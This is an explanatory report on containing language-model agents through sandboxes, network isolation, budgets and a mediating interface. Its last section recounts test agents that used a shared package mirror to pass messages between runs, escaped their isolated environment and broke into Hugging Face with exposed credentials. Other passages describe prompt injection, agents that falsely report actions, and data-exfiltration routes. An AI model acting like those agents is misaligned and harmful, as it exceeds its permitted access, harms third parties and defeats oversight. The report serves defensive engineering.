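# Sandboxing a language model's tool use: network isolation, call and time budgets, and one logged interface for every action

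## How a model acts through tools, and what can go wrong

Sandboxing a language model's tool use means limiting, with ordinary software, what the model's requests can do to files, machines and networks. On its own, a large language model can only take in text and produce text. Developers connect it to programs that run commands, edit files, search the web or send email so that it can do practical work. Through these programs, a mistake in the model's text can delete a directory or leak a password. Engineers contain the damage mainly by running the model's code without network access, capping the number of calls and the time it may use, and sending all its requests through one interface that checks and records them.

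Anthropic's engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company now routinely gives its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier.

### One tool call, step by step

A tool call is a model's structured request for other software to do something, such as run a command or fetch a page. The harness is the ordinary program that sends text to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. An agent is a model and its harness working on a task through repeated tool calls. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

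*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the current folder and the user's request. Each entry in the tool list gives a tool's name, its description and the arguments it accepts. The shell tool, which runs commands on the computer, accepts a command, a working directory and a timeout.

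At this point the model outputs a small block of JSON, a standard text format for structured data, rather than an answer to the user. The block contains the tool's name, a command that prints the README, the folder to run it in and an identifier for the call. Nothing happens on the computer until the harness parses the block and runs the command. The harness then collects the printed text, appends it to the prompt under the same identifier and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model may respond with another call, such as one that edits the file. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without making another call. Bolin notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

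An attempt is one run of an agent at one task, from a fresh start to a result or a stop. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and distinguishes its transcript from its outcome. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. This difference matters for safety because a model's account of what it did is weak evidence of what happened.

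### Why limits can sit outside the model

The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Between the model's request and its effect, there is always a point where ordinary software can refuse, and refusal works equally well whether the model is confused, deceived or hostile. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls this point the execution boundary and argues that enforcement is possible only there. Some research systems explicitly separate the model's role from the software's. In the experiments of *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), the model selects tools and fills in their arguments, while the runtime (called the harness in this report) enforces budgets, dispatches the calls and records them. Jin (2026), in *Agentao*, describes a runtime that treats the model's output as a proposal and leaves authorisation to the host program.

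Operating systems have worked this way for decades. A program cannot write to the disk directly. It must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the program's permissions and then carries out the request or refuses it. Pirch and colleagues describe agents in the same terms, treating the model as an untrusted user, the harness as the kernel, and the tools as system calls, the fixed set of requests that a kernel accepts.

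The simpler alternative is to write the rule into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compared the two approaches on 200 tasks per model. In one condition, the prompt named the authorised tools and forbade the rest. In another, a proxy (a program that sits between two others and passes messages along) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the written rule in 11.5% of tasks. With the proxy, every model's violation rate was zero. *Subjects, Not Authors*, which summarises a test of such a proxy, reports violation rates of 4.0% to 37.0% when the prompt lists the allowed tools.

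The zero follows from the design, since a model cannot select a tool it is not offered. The test also forced the model to pick a tool every time, which probably raised the number of violations, and newer models may obey better. The comparison still shows that models sometimes break a written rule, and that how often they do so varies a lot from model to model. It does not measure harm done through a permitted tool.

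Some tools run outside the developer's control, which affects where the check should go. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer's program usually learns of those calls only after they have finished, so the developer has to rely on Anthropic's limits or switch the tool off. Similarly, Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool but not tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside tools to agents. Bolin says that those tools must enforce their own guardrails.

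The action executed can also differ from the one the model requested. A shell command passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the program that acts, and each one parses the text again. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts five such steps and examines 47,828 shell calls from working sessions on Windows at one company. The Bash tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. The alteration rate comes from six developers on one operating system and may not apply elsewhere, though all ten harnesses measured altered at least one call. A checker that reads only the model's request can therefore approve one command while a slightly different one runs, which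 is a good reason to confine the running program as well as inspect the request.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic groups the dangers by who starts them. The user may misuse the agent or be careless with it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five foreign partner agencies, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere on the file system. Someone asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

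The model may also misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. ASD's ACSC describes an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime, and which disables security updates because they require reboots. Anthropic has found that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid.

Outside attackers are the remaining source of trouble. They can attack the harness or the sandbox as they would any other software, or they can use prompt injection, which means placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate.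 This works because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It receives both as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

In practice, these causes can overlap and be hard to tell apart. A user who pastes in a stranger's instructions is both careless and under attack, and the resulting tool call may look like an ordinary mistake by the model. A limit at the execution boundary is useful because it applies without anyone having to identify the cause. For example, Anthropic observes that nobody can steal a password from a sandbox that never contained it.

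### Blast radius, and what it consists of

Risk has two parts, the probability that something fails and the damage if it does. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. For example, a model might only be able to read a company's database in one job, but also be able to write to it in another. In either job, the model is about equally likely to follow a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's email. The worst result in the first job is a leak, but in the second the database could also be corrupted or emptied. Removing write access reduces the blast radius, while training the model better or asking a person to approve each step mostly lowers the probability of failure.

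ASD's ACSC says an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce. The risk also depends on the model's skill, because a stronger model can do more with the same access. Anthropic says it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too high.

Much of an agent's access depends on its credentials and its egress, meaning the outbound network connections it can make. A credential is a key, token or password that lets its holder act on another system. That system generally does whatever the credential permits, whether the holder is an employee, an agent or a thief. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how an early design for its hosted agents ran model-written code in the same isolated container as the credentials. A prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment was then enough to expose them. Anthropic moved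 the tokens for outside tools into a vault beyond the sandbox. A proxy now fetches the right token and makes the call, so the model's code never has access to the token.

Egress is traffic that leaves the sandbox for any other system, whether a website abroad or a file server in the same building. The term "internet access" can obscure the second case. Credentials and egress each make the other more dangerous. Code that reads a secret achieves little if it cannot send the secret anywhere or use it on another machine, but with an open connection the same code can cause a breach.

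The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the containment to hold. For a typical agent, it includes the sandbox software, the operating system, the program that checks calls, and the credential store. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a teaching text, also includes firmware and hardware. A serious bug in any of these components can break the containment, so designers try to keep the list short.

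Sources disagree about whether the model belongs on the list of trusted components. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) because tampering with them undermines the security of the whole system. It also calls the model an "untrusted code generator". Both statements can be true of an agent as a product. For containment, though, the model has to stay off the list, because the limits are meant for cases where the model does the wrong thing.

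### The three limits

A sandbox is an execution environment in which software or hardware outside the running code limits what that code can do. Containers and virtual machines are common examples. A network-less sandbox has no network connection, except possibly one channel to the interface that checks the agent's calls. It is meant mainly to keep data from leaving and the agent's code from reaching other machines. If a hidden instruction in a README leads the model to write a script that uploads the user's files, the script runs but the upload fails. Removing the network connection does not protect files inside the sandbox, so the agent can still ruin the folder it is working in.

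A budget is an enforced ceiling on calls, time, tokens or money, which an operator can set for one call, one attempt or a whole set of attempts. Its main purpose is to stop runaway consumption, which can happen without an attacker. ASD's ACSC describes a group of agents that keep replanning and handing vague subtasks to one another until the volume of tool calls strains the system. Dehghantanha lists a deliberate version, "Denial of Cash", in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill. Many agent loops already contain some cap, but it may not cover the whole attempt. For example, Anthropic's server-side tool loop pauses after a set number of rounds, but the developer's program can then send the conversation back and continue, so the cap limits only a single request. Budgets also do little against fast harm, because a destructive action such as deleting a database can take only one call.

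The mediator, or choke point, is the single interface through which every model request and tool call must pass. Its main purposes are to block unauthorised actions and log every action. ASD's ACSC recommends a central decision point that verifies authorisation for each request, and warns against systems that check permissions once at start-up and then rely on a stale approval. AI Engineer distinguishes whether a request is well formed, whether the requester may make it, and whether the resulting program is confined to the powers it was given, which such checks tend to conflate. For example, a well-formed request to erase the customer records should still fail the authorisation check.

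None of these limits works well alone. If the sandbox has an open network, code inside it can make its own connections and bypass the mediator, so the mediator's log will look complete when it is not. Without a mediator, each tool can count only its own calls, so an agent that spreads its work over ten tools can use up ten separate budgets.

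## Isolating the code that a model runs

A sandbox limits code from the outside, so a good test of a proposed sandbox is whether its limits would hold if an attacker had written all the code inside. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) designs a sandbox for coding agents that treats the agent as hostile and in full control of everything inside.

Programs reach files, the network and other programs through system calls to a kernel. The main kinds of sandbox differ in which kernel receives those calls, and so in how much of the host (the machine running the sandbox) a single bug could expose.

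### What each kind shares with the host

A process sandbox runs the program as an ordinary process that shares almost everything with the host, but the host's kernel blocks some of its system calls. macOS has a built-in mechanism for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a process a restricted view of the file system, seccomp limits which system calls it can make, and Landlock limits which files and network ports it can use. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap. It lets shell commands read files, confines their writing to the working folder and turns the network off by default. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the limits also cover every script and program that a command starts, which is important because a one-line build command can start many others. Because the sandbox restricts reading less than writing, a command may be able to open a private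 key stored elsewhere on the disk, and then only the network limit stops it from sending the key away.

The weak point is the host's kernel, because a program can take over the machine if one of the permitted system calls has a serious flaw. gVisor's *Introduction to gVisor security* describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". gVisor is a competing design, so its developers have a reason to stress this. But Wang and Zheng (2026), who present their own process sandbox in *Sandlock*, take much the same view. They exclude kernel flaws from the threats that Sandlock addresses, and recommend a virtual machine for hostile code from many customers.

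Containers rely on the same kernel but hide more of the host. Namespaces give the program its own list of processes, users and network interfaces, and control groups (cgroups) cap its memory and processor time. Most of the security still comes from seccomp, which filters system calls. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Firecracker* that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A filter that allows enough calls for ordinary software to run therefore leaves much of the kernel exposed.

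The software that sets up a container can also fail. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, cites a flaw in runc, the program that starts the containers in many agent sandboxes. The design depended on a new container holding no reference to the host's files, but runc had left one open. Its developers have since patched the flaw. If runc had been running inside a virtual machine, the flaw would have exposed only that machine's files.

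gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host without using a full virtual machine. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls in the language Go. When code in the sandbox requests its process number, for example, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and replies, and the host's kernel never receives the request. The Sentry does make some system calls of its own, but only from a short permitted list, and a slightly more privileged helper called the Gofer handles what the Sentry cannot. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. The price is compatibility, since a program cannot use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks. gVisor also offers no protection against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the processor's timing and similar traces.

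A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor's hardware and a program called a hypervisor keep the guest away from the host's memory and devices. Code inside can use every feature of the guest kernel, or crash it, and the host is still protected. That protection depends on the hypervisor and its supporting software, which can be large. QEMU, a long-established program for running virtual machines, has over 1.4 million lines of code. Amazon's Firecracker has about 50,000, because it leaves out nearly all the devices that a server program doesn't need. It runs microVMs, virtual machines stripped down so that each starts quickly and exposes little to attack. Firecracker gives the guest a raw virtual disk instead of access to the host's file system, whose code is large and complex. It also runs inside a process sandbox that permits 24 system calls, in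 case a guest takes over Firecracker.

This order of strength is only approximate. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but considers it unsettled how Seatbelt compares with microVMs, because the answer depends on the attacker. A badly configured virtual machine can also be weaker than a carefully configured process sandbox, and capable models may find bugs in hypervisors too.

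### What isolation costs

Published start-up times for Firecracker range from 125 milliseconds to 2.4 seconds, mostly because the studies measured different things. Agache and colleagues timed a minimal guest without a network until its kernel launched its first program. *Nanvix* (2026), a paper on a new operating system for cloud servers, timed start-up until the first reply from a small web server, including the network set-up. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) started Firecracker through a container manager. The table gives median times from *Nanvix* on the left and start-up times from *Goldilocks Isolation* on the right.

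| What starts | Time to first web reply | Container start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process, no sandbox | 3 ms | – |
| Docker container | – | 570 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 680 ms |
| Firecracker, from scratch | 1,055 ms | 2,400 ms |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | – |

The two columns are not comparable with each other, but in both, Firecracker starts much more slowly than gVisor when it boots from scratch. In *Nanvix*'s tests, one in a hundred gVisor starts took about 1.2 seconds or more, which the median doesn't show. The choice of guest kernel can affect start time as much as the choice of sandbox. Agache and colleagues found that Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to start than their stripped-down one.

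A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine that has already booted, so restoring one avoids most of the startup wait. It can also include the packages and data that a task needs, which saves the time of loading them. *Readie* (2026) speeds up sandboxes for agents by choosing a set of snapshots likely to suit code that the system has not run before.

Process sandboxes add very little start-up delay. Wang and Zheng measured about 5 milliseconds for Sandlock, and a Docker container took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same trivial command. Start-up time matters when a harness creates a new sandbox for every command, since an agent may run dozens in a minute. It matters much less when one sandbox lasts for the whole attempt, because even a one-second start is small compared with the model's own delays. In the hospital-oriented system of *Caging the Agents* (2026), the model took between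 half a second and three seconds to respond, while gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. gVisor also slowed sequential file reading by 20 to 40%, but this did not noticeably delay the agents' responses.

How much a sandbox slows a program depends on what the program does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no added overhead for calculation or memory access, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor. The overhead comes from system calls, file operations and networking. At the Chinese company Ant, according to gVisor (2021), 70% of the applications running on gVisor had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%. Firecracker's weakness in 2020 was disk access, with a guest managing about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of over 340,000. That would slow a busy database much more than an agent that edits source files.

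Speed is therefore rarely a good reason to run an agent without a sandbox, but many people still run agents without one. In Prasakis's survey of 68 coding-agent users, fewer than 40% used a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university contacts and treats the result as anecdotal. Respondents' complaints included difficult installation and trouble sharing files between the sandbox and the host.

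### Files that cross the boundary

An agent usually needs some of the user's files. Mounting a folder makes it appear inside the sandbox, which is a deliberate exception to the isolation. Even a perfect hypervisor can't protect a mounted folder from an agent that has permission to change it.

Designers can reduce the risk of sharing a folder by choosing how to mount it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, offers read-only, read-write and read-write-no-delete modes. The last prevents accidental mass deletion, but a program that can write to a file can generally still replace its contents with nonsense. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes microVMs for coding agents in which the user can share no folder, share one directly with full write access, or use clone mode. In clone mode, the virtual machine mounts the project read-only and the agent edits a private copy,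 from which the user later fetches the changes. Sandlock can similarly keep a single command's changes separate until someone commits or discards them.

Read-only access still lets the agent read everything in the folder. Docker warns that clone mode exposes files that Git ignores, such as the `.env` files where developers often keep passwords, so those secrets need to be stored outside the folder.

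Symbolic links, which are small files that point to another path, make it harder to check which file a program is opening. Suppose an agent may open files only under `/work`, and that folder contains a link called `/work/notes` that points to `/home/ana/private`. A checker that looks only at the text of the request will approve `/work/notes/keys.txt` because it begins with `/work`. The operating system then follows the link and opens `/home/ana/private/keys.txt`. To prevent this, the checker has to resolve the link first and compare the real location with the permitted folder. Anthropic lists this as a trap it had to avoid in Cowork. Seatbelt also checks the resolved path. On macOS, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a rule for the runtime folder has to name the second path.

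Even a check in the right order can be out of date if the program replaces the link after the check but before the file is opened. Wang and Zheng avoid this race by having the kernel apply path rules at the moment of access. Hard links are a separate problem. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so there is no pointer to resolve and the path doesn't show that the file has another name. Docker acknowledges that if a file in a directly mounted folder is a hard link to one outside it, the agent can read and change the outside file, and that its own file access policies don't prevent this. Clone mode blocks the change because the mount is read-only.

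Files that the agent writes can also do harm after the sandbox has closed. Git runs scripts called hooks when someone commits a change, for example, and build files and editor settings can start programs too. If an agent alters one of these files, the user may later run it on the host with full privileges. Docker advises users to review such files as they would a contribution from a stranger, and notes that Git's usual list of changes omits hooks. Anthropic offers a sandbox runtime, separate from Claude Code's built-in sandbox, that blocks writes to hooks and several other risky files. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the runtime on Linux builds its list of blocked files once at launch, so the list does not cover any repository that the agent creates later.

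A project can also already contain a harmful file when the user opens it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the most direct case, it ran a command from the settings. The flaws came from the mistaken assumption that opening a folder is harmless. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has agreed. Rashidi lists two Claude Code flaws of this kind from the US government's vulnerability database, one of which could leak the user's API keys, the credentials for Anthropic's models.

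### Where the harness should sit

A harness can run inside the sandbox with the code that the model runs, or outside it, and the choice affects who can change the limits. Anthropic has tried several arrangements across three products.

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on the company's own servers and gives each session a temporary file system. The code has no access to the user's computer, so it cannot damage the user's files or work on them in place. Anthropic mainly has to protect its own infrastructure, and its customers from one another.

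Claude Code has to work on the user's machine. It originally asked permission before writing files, running commands or using the network, on the assumption that developers can judge a shell command. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention the more requests they saw. Adding the process sandbox reduced prompts by 84%. The harness still runs outside the sandbox and decides for each command whether to apply it, so a persuasive injected instruction or an inattentive approval by the user can cause a command to run without the sandbox.

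Most Cowork users are not programmers, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their judgement. The first version ran the whole agent, including its harness, inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Only the chosen workspace and Claude's settings folder were visible from inside, and credentials stayed in the host's keychain. No process outside had the authority to make an exception, so no prompt or click could obtain one. However, if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too and could not help the user find out why. Company security teams also complained that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

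Anthropic then moved the harness to the host and kept only code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now respond and help with debugging when the virtual machine crashes. Anthropic judges the effect on security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still applies the same file and network limits to the code. That argument is fair for the code but doesn't cover the harness, which is now part of the trusted computing base. The harness parses the model's output on the host, where a bug in it could do damage with the user's privileges.

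Moving the harness to the host also has a security benefit. An agent that gains administrator rights inside the guest can rewrite file permissions, switch off a process sandbox and alter any program there, including a harness and its records. It can't reach a harness on the host unless its code escapes the guest. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, find that industry and research are both moving towards this separation, which they call a push to "decouple the brain from the hands". The separation seems the better default, provided that the harness is small and treats the model's output as hostile input.

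Designers should assume that the agent will become administrator at some point. Docker grants the agent those rights from the start so that it can install software, and relies on the hypervisor for isolation. After that, only limits enforced from outside the guest still hold. In Docker's design, these include the read-only mount in clone mode and a network proxy on the host. In Cowork's virtual machine, two of the six main isolation mechanisms would still hold. Anthropic kept the other four simple because the outer two provide most of the protection. Similarly, according to gVisor's *Security Model*, even a privileged user inside the sandbox can change only virtual resources, such as the sandbox's own clock.

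Anthropic also moved Cowork's local MCP servers, which connect an agent to other software on the computer, from the virtual machine to the host. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and tended to break when its software changed, and some had to communicate with programs on the host anyway. The drawback is that the virtual machine no longer confines them. Anthropic treats them like any other software that a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

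### Cases that test the definition

A command filter reads each command before it runs and rejects those on a forbidden list. It runs outside the model's code but places no limit on a program that has started, so it is not a sandbox. Such lists are also easy to get wrong. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 lists from public code repositories, in which a language model proposed ways around each list and the testers ran them to check. Depending on the type of evasion, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed. Wang and Zheng's sandbox checks command names for warning signs, but they call this "not a containment boundary" because hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version. Claude Code's auto mode filters actions with a model but still misses about 17% of those that go beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox.

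A restricted Python interpreter, from which a developer has removed the functions that open files and start programs, is a less obvious case. It fails the definition because nothing outside the model's code enforces the limit. The restrictions are objects in the same memory as the code, which may be able to restore the removed functions. Some language runtimes do meet the definition because their designers built them to isolate code. WebAssembly, a compact instruction format for running untrusted programs, is an example, since the code can reach only what the runtime gives it. Prasakis accordingly counts language runtimes as a separate class of isolation. Agache and colleagues point out, however, that running several customers' code in one process makes side-channel attacks harder to prevent. Amazon rejected the approach for its cloud services because customers needed to run arbitrary Linux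 programs. An agent that has to compile code or run a project's existing tests often has to run such programs too.

Calling an agent "sandboxed" can be misleading, because some of its tools may run outside the sandbox. Like Codex's, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not MCP servers, and Claude Code's file-editing tools and hooks also run directly on the host. The operating system blocks a shell command that tries to overwrite a file outside the workspace, but only Claude Code's own permission rules can block the same change made through the file-editing tool. Anthropic therefore considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work, and advises users who switch off permission prompts to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

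## What having no network means

Engineers use "no internet" for at least four set-ups. The sandbox may have no network interface, an interface with no route to the outside, one permitted channel, or access only to a company's internal services. How easily data can get out depends largely on the set-up.

### Four conditions under one name

A network interface is the real or simulated device through which an operating system sends and receives traffic. A sandbox without one usually still has a loopback, which only connects programs inside the sandbox to one another. Code there cannot look up domain names or contact other machines over IPv4 or IPv6, the older and newer internet addressing systems. Data can still leave through shared folders and through the text that a command prints, which the harness sends to the model. The agent may also have network access through its other tools. If a command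 prints a password and the harness offers a web search tool, the model can put the password into a search query.

A sandbox can also have a network interface but no route for traffic to leave its network, a setup Docker calls an internal network. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* describes several gaps in this setup. The sandbox can reach other containers on the same network, and sometimes services on the host. Firewall rules for IPv4 don't affect IPv6, so an administrator who blocks one may leave the other open. Docker also still supplies a resolver, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses.

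The DNS resolver can carry data out of the sandbox. If it has no stored address for a name, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. Code in the sandbox chooses which name to look up, so it can put data in the name. The data then leaves even though the sandbox never opened a connection to the outside.

A virtual machine on Amazon's cloud can request information about itself from a fixed local address, 169.254.169.254, and the reply may include temporary credentials. Removing the machine's route to the internet does not block these requests, because the cloud provider answers them locally. Sandboxed code can then use the credentials on any cloud service it can still reach.

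When a sandbox has one permitted channel, a firewall outside it accepts traffic to a single destination and drops the rest. In the production system that simedw describes, each run has its own small network, and the only permitted destination is one port on a proxy. The firewall drops name lookups and traffic to other ports on the host, and IPv6 is off. The proxy looks up names itself and blocks any that lead to a private or local address, including the metadata address. Environment variables in the sandbox point programs to the proxy, but they are only a convenience because a program can ignore them. Data can still leave through any destination the proxy allows.

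In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the default sandbox for cybersecurity evaluations has only one outside connection, to the model's API, the service through which programs query the model. The API keys stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic wants evaluators to verify this configuration before every evaluation.

In the remaining set-up, the sandbox can reach internal services, such as package mirrors, file stores and caches, but no public address. An engineer can infer very little about containment from this, because those services have their own network connections.

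| Condition | Name lookups | IPv6 | Cloud metadata address | Shared caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interface | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Only through a shared folder |
| Interface, no outward route | Often work | Works unless blocked separately | Often reachable on a cloud machine | Reachable if on the same network |
| One permitted channel | Only the proxy makes them | Blocked if the firewall covers it | Blocked if both firewall and proxy refuse it | Only if the proxy passes requests to one |
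| Internal services only | Usually work | Depends on the firewall | Often reachable on a cloud machine | Reachable |

Only a sandbox with no interface, or one whose single channel leads to the mediator, counts as network-less.

### A missing connection and a missing path

Containment can be studied with a directed graph, in which each node is a machine or service and an edge, drawn as an arrow from X to Y, means that X can send data to Y. A path is a chain of edges followed in the direction of the arrows. A sandbox has no direct internet access if no edge runs from it to the internet. To be isolated from the internet, it must also have no path there through other machines or services.

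Consider five nodes. Sandboxes A and B run separate attempts. The mirror is an internal server that supplies both with software packages. The registry is the public service from which the mirror gets those packages, and the web stands for every other outside machine. Data can flow in both directions between these pairs:

- A and the mirror
- B and the mirror
- the mirror and the registry
- the mirror and the web
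- the registry and the web

The mirror can reach the web because nobody restricted its traffic. Administrators tend to trust their servers more than they trust a sandbox.

We can find everything that A can reach by starting with a set that contains only A and repeatedly adding every node that receives an edge from a node in the set, until the set stops growing. The first round adds the mirror. The second adds B, the registry and the web, so the set now contains every node in the graph. A has no edge to the web, but data from A can get there in two steps, through the mirror.

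The table shows the effect of removing edges.

| Edges removed | Paths left from A to the web | Path left from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | A → mirror → web, and A → mirror → registry → web | A → mirror → B |
| Mirror → web | A → mirror → registry → web | A → mirror → B |
| Mirror → web and mirror → registry | None | A → mirror → B |
| A → mirror | None | None |

Restricting the mirror to the registry is an improvement, but it still leaves a path for data to get out. The mirror may pass on the name of each package that A requests, and the name can carry data. An agent that has found a registry account's credential may also be able to publish a package there for anyone to read. To close the path on the mirror's side, an administrator has to remove both of the mirror's outgoing edges. This works for any number of sandboxes, but they can still exchange data through the mirror.

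Removing the edge from A to the mirror solves both problems for A. This is impossible over an ordinary network connection, because A must send a request to download anything. An administrator can instead copy the packages onto a disk and attach it to the sandbox as read-only, so that packages reach A but nothing flows back to the mirror. B also needs a read-only disk in place of its connection, since it could otherwise still send data out through the mirror.

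A path in this graph shows only that data could travel along it. It is safer to include every connection the network permits, even one through a mirror that is not meant to forward arbitrary messages to the web, because a single bug could turn the mirror into a general relay. It is also safer to treat each service along a path to the web as part of the trusted computing base. In a large company, this may make the trusted computing base uncomfortably big, which is a reason to remove connections from the network itself.

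### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment with no direct internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the causes to April.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, carried out most of the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released commercially, also took part.

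Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. Agents often need to install packages, so OpenAI hosted Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, and had containers use it instead of public registries. Artifactory corresponds to the mirror in the five-node example. Some workloads could also use WebCache, an internal service that gave access to web content under central controls. OpenAI wanted to keep the agents useful while limiting and recording their contact with the outside.

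#### A message board between separate runs

Agents used Artifactory to communicate before they used it to get out of the sandbox. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It could not reach the files, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed, but it happened to leave a file there.

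Four days later, an agent in another training run lacked a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May, other agents began to find such notes and gradually added requests and replies of their own.

OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential so that they could fetch packages. The agents could also use it to upload files, so data could pass from one run to another through Artifactory without any software flaw. Separate containers therefore did not make the runs independent of one another, contrary to what had been assumed.

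The board also meant that attempts no longer started fresh. An agent's discoveries normally disappear with its container, but those posted on Artifactory were available to all later agents. On 10 July, for example, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board, where agents in later evaluations could pick them up. An operator who treats a thousand runs as independent when estimating risk will therefore underestimate it if the runs share storage.

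Deleting the obvious notes may not close such a channel, because agents can pass messages through any value that one run can set and another can read. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, agents wrote their messages in folder names instead of in files.

#### The route out

By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet through it. Isolation had depended on the package service only fetching packages. The same day, other agents used WebCache to write to Hugging Face with access tokens that users had exposed publicly. WebCache could be used this way because it fetched live pages and passed on write requests, which made it a proxy. The agents also set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service, in effect adding a node to OpenAI's graph. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in.

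In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Heavy agent traffic made it unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, built a replacement, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions it knew about. The replacement came online early on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed the next day. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

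These repairs improved the mirror, but the sandboxes could still reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could still reach the internet, so one more unknown flaw was enough to open a route out. A firewall that blocked Artifactory's outbound traffic would have closed this route whatever flaws the software contained, provided the firewall ran on a separate system that the agents couldn't control.

An episode on 9 July shows the difference between an edge and a path. An agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked that connection, as intended, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

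#### Consequences

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks. Between 10 and 13 July, they combined exposed user credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production dataset workers, gain administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters, and download four private code repositories. It took them under 13 hours to go from running code on one worker to controlling machines in several clusters.

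Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions by Hugging Face's count, most of which failed. OpenAI said in July that its models had broken into four accounts on four services in total. One was on Modal, a cloud computing company, where a customer had left an application open to the public. Modal's own platform was not compromised. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

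Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own evaluations on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

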